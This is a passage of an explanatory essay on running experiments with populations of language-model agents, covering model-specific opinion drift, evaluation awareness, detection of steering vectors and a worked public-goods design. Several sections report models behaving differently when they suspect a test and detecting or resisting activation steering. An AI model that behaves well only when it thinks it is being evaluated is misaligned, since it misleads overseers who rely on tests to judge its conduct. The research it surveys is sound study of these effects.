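This lack of variety can change a group's outcome as well as the precision of the estimate. In the earlier example of ten agents deciding whether to share, the whole group switched at once because every base-model agent had the same threshold. People would have different thresholds. The most willing might join after seeing two sharers and bring in others, while the most reluctant might never join. A sharp threshold among copies is therefore weak evidence of a sharp threshold among people.

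### The base model's own leanings

Agents on the same model also share tendencies that no experimenter gave them. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) measured how these tendencies affect a discussion. In each run, ten agents on one model discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Each agent had a one-sentence character description, and their starting opinions were spread evenly between opposition and support. In every round, the agents read the previous statements, wrote new ones and answered six survey questions, which the researchers combined into a score from −1 to 1. In a control condition, the agents only answered the questions.

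The researchers compared six models, with five discussion runs each. The table shows the standard deviation of the ten opinions after 20 rounds. The standard deviation was 0.47 at the start.

| Model | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
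| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Agents' opinions moved closer together during discussions in all six models, but talking wasn't always the cause. Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without talking, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents stayed further apart when they talked than when they didn't. Answering the same survey 20 times was enough to move opinions, in a direction that depended on the model, so measuring the effect of talking requires a comparison with agents that answer the survey without talking.

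The researchers also ran groups with five firm supporters and five firm opponents. Without discussion, every agent in the five models tested stayed on its side. With discussion, all the GPT-4.1 agents still did, but only 60 percent of the Claude Opus 5 agents. (Another 20 percent crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably ended exactly in the middle.)

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues advise researchers to report which model they used, as they would report the demographics of a human sample, and ideally to vary it. Their evidence is limited because each condition had only three to five runs and prompts set all the opinions. However, the models ranked similarly on a second topic, the four-day work week (a rank correlation of 0.83). A base model that converges by itself could make a few persuasive agents in a population experiment look influential when they had no effect.

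Models also differ in how strongly they react to superficial changes. Ye and colleagues gave players in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma the same strategic persona written as prose, a list or a table. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. Steering lets all agents read the same text, but the experimenter still has to choose that text, and a result may depend on the choice.

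### Agents that recognize the experiment

Models can often infer from the instructions what an experiment is about. *The PIMMUR Principles* tested this by giving six recent models the instructions from the 576 studies. They were right in 65.2 percent of cases, and in about 95 percent for the Dictator Game, the Ultimatum Game and similar bargaining games. Older models were right in 50.8 percent of cases in a pilot, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the increase may come from the different mix of studies.

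A model that can name the experiment when asked may not think of it while playing. But there is some evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from remarking that it was being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. If agents behave better when they suspect a test, laboratory populations will look more cooperative than deployed ones. In a study that uses models to simulate people, a model that recognizes a famous experiment may reproduce the published result.

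Awareness of being evaluated may shift all the results without affecting the comparison between conditions if it is equally strong in each one. A treatment that changes this awareness is a greater danger. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that a vector can make open models mention more often that they are being evaluated, though the size of the effect varies by model. A generosity vector could accidentally have the same effect if its positive examples look more like test questions than its negative ones.

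*The PIMMUR Principles* says that agents should not be told a study's design, but Gui and Toubia advise explaining it. The right choice depends on the model's task. Researchers can safely explain the whole study to a model that predicts what customers will buy, because it is not playing the customer. When agents play against one another, researchers can tell them that chance determined their starting money, but should not tell them the hypothesis.

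### Agents that notice the steering

Models can sometimes detect a vector added to their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that someone might inject a thought, then added a vector for a concept such as text in capital letters. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models could detect a vector that the researchers had added during an earlier turn and then removed.

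In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters could detect steering vectors. Without training, the models reported a vector in 0 to 8 percent of trials. After fine-tuning for the task, the best model reported it in 95.5 percent of trials, with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates in open models, and much higher ones after the researchers suppressed the models' tendency to refuse requests. Ordinary tests may therefore underestimate how well models can detect steering.

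Training models to notice steering vectors did not help them resist steering. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models toward wrong answers, the trained models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained ones. The training also raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 1 to 23 percent, even without steering.

Some models resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models toward topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8 percent of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Fan and colleagues steered toward risk, broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, although the vector was still active. An instruction to get back on track after any digression raised the rate to 14.8 percent. Agents playing a game about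 money may resist steering toward generosity less, because generosity is more relevant to the game than an unrelated topic would be. But a prompt that tells agents to stay focused could weaken the steering, and a group with ten steered agents might then behave as if it had eight or nine.

Detection matters most when agents can talk to each other. Suppose a steered agent mentions a strange thought in 1 percent of its messages. If five steered agents send 20 messages each, the chance that the group receives at least one such remark is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The other agents might then react to that remark rather than to the steered agents' generosity. A random vector may be a poor control, since one of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained models, Gemma 2 9B, failed to detect random vectors 94 percent of the time. A vector for an unrelated trait would be a better control.

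### From small models to leading ones

Most steering experiments use open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The evidence on whether the experiments' results carry over to those systems is indirect.

Steering seems to work in larger models. Anthropic's experiment shows that a developer can steer a strong commercial model, and Riemer and colleagues' pricing vectors worked in all but the smallest of the Qwen3 models they tested.

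It is less clear how larger models respond to steering. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, Llama-3.3-70B resisted more than the four smaller models, which all recovered in fewer than 1 percent of answers. The researchers can't tell whether size, architecture or training made the difference. The most capable models Lindsey tested were generally the best at noticing vectors. But among the untrained models Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama noticed them less often than the 8-billion one (1.7 against 8.1 percent).

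Group outcomes may transfer even less well between models. Among the six models that discussed electric cars, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with the least disagreement and its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, with the most. Since results can differ this much between successive versions, a curve measured on a 7-billion-parameter model may not describe a leading model.

Prompts work on every model, so they can help test whether findings from steered agents on an open model transfer to a leading one. An experimenter could run the same population on the open model with steered agents and then with prompted ones, after adjusting both until they give equal amounts in a Dictator Game. If the results agree, running the prompted version on the leading model is a reasonable test of transfer. If they differ, the prompted version can't replace the steered one.

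### The dispute over simulated people

Anthis and colleagues think researchers can overcome five difficulties in simulating people: too little variety, misrepresentation of particular groups, sycophancy, humanlike answers produced in unhumanlike ways, and poor performance in new situations. Their main evidence is a study of 70 survey experiments. After adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variation in average effects, compared with 84 percent for laypeople's predictions. In another study, agents built from interviews with 1,052 people reproduced those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

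Predicted effects can correlate closely with measured effects and still be the wrong size. Gui and Toubia point out that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects in those 70 experiments. Anthis and colleagues claim only that simulations are ready for pilot and exploratory studies. They see promise in steering vectors but recommend caution until researchers have validated them further.

Larooij and Törnberg doubt that the problems will be solved so easily. Of the 35 studies they reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Researchers trust a traditional simulation when its rules are simple enough for a reader to trace cause and effect, or when it has been carefully calibrated to data. Language models are too complex to trace this way and are hard to calibrate.

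Cost makes proper testing harder. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 agents cost $5 on a cheap model in mid-2025 and $100 on a better one. Trying ten values each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and would therefore cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the second figure as half a million, apparently by mistake.)

Neither side names the other, but each has an answer to the other's main point. Anthis and colleagues argue that theoretical objections can settle little and that researchers should test simulations on new human data, ideally with preregistered predictions. When a simulation matches human data well, Larooij and Törnberg ask which features matched. A realistic writing style is weak evidence for a simulation of how opinions spread, and a model may have been trained on the published result it appears to reproduce. Anthis and colleagues can point to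 three studies that tried to rule out this prior exposure by using data the models could not have been trained on.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the survey successes involve simulated people who answer alone, while the review is about agents that influence one another. Predicting each person's answer to a survey doesn't help much in predicting whether ten people will talk one another into sharing. For populations, the critics have the better case so far. Steering partly answers their complaint about opaque models, because the experimenter can change something inside the model and observe the effect, but this explains the outcome only if the vector changes the trait it is named after.

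### A worked design

An experiment might test whether generous agents make the agents around them share. Ten agents each receive 10 points in every round and either keep them or put them into a pool. The program doubles the pool and divides it equally among all ten. An agent that contributes gets back only 2 points from its own 10, but if all contribute, each ends the round with 20. The agents can send each other short messages. The prompt labels the two choices Q and R and comes in three wordings, which the experimenter assigns to runs at random.

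The outcome is the share of unmodified agents that contribute during the last five of 20 rounds, one number per run. If these agents ignore the others, it will be the same for every number of modified agents, k. The experimenter uses k = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, with five ways of filling the k places:

- agents steered with a generosity vector, built from decisions about money with openly selfish choices as the contrast;
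- agents steered with an equally long vector for an unrelated trait, such as formal language;
- agents with an adapter trained on generous decisions in games that rule out rival motives;
- agents with a control adapter, trained on the base model's own decisions in the same games;
- silent programs that repeat the contributions recorded from the steered generous agents.

The silent programs show how much of the effect comes from contributions alone. If unmodified agents respond to them as they do to the generous agents, the vector's other changes did not matter much for this outcome. If they respond differently, the messages affected the outcome, and side effects of the vector become a serious rival explanation.

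The experimenter runs the whole experiment on three open models from different developers. For each model, they adjust both generosity treatments until an agent that plays alone gives about $50 of $100 in a Dictator Game. The solo tests also check whether the agent can state the payoffs, whether it lies, and what it assumes about its wealth and the other players. The experimenter builds every vector from five different sets of examples and trains every adapter with five seeds, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky version.

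There are 21 conditions per model, because k = 0 is the same for all five treatments. At 100 runs per condition, the three models require 6,300 runs and a little over a million decisions by language models. Half of the runs start from an invented record in which everyone contributed and half from one in which nobody did, in case the group can settle in either state.

If every run ends with either all or none of the unmodified agents contributing, the standard deviation between runs is at most 0.5. The difference between two conditions on one model then has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or 20 for a single starting record. With 30 runs per condition, the margin would be 25 points even with both starting records combined. Differences between versions of a vector or adapter would widen these margins.

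To detect drift, the experimenter copies each agent at rounds 10 and 20 and has the copy play a Dictator Game with a stranger. The experimenter also asks the copies what they think the situation is for and whether they noticed anything unusual. Runs in which agents mention an experiment or strange thoughts stay in the main analysis. The treatment may have caused those remarks, so dropping the runs would make the groups no longer comparable.

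If contributions rise with both the steering vector and the fine-tuned adapter, but not with their controls, generosity is the likely cause. If this happens on all three models, the claim can extend to agents on similar models in this game, but if it happens on only one, the claim is limited to that model. An experiment with prompted agents on a leading model can then test whether the result carries over.

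Testing a claim about people requires groups of people, with silent programs filling the k places. Thirty groups at each of the five values of k would take 900 participants. The experimenter should publish the predicted curve before recruiting anyone. If the simulation predicts a jump between k = 2 and k = 4, testing only those two values would take 420 participants but could miss a jump elsewhere.
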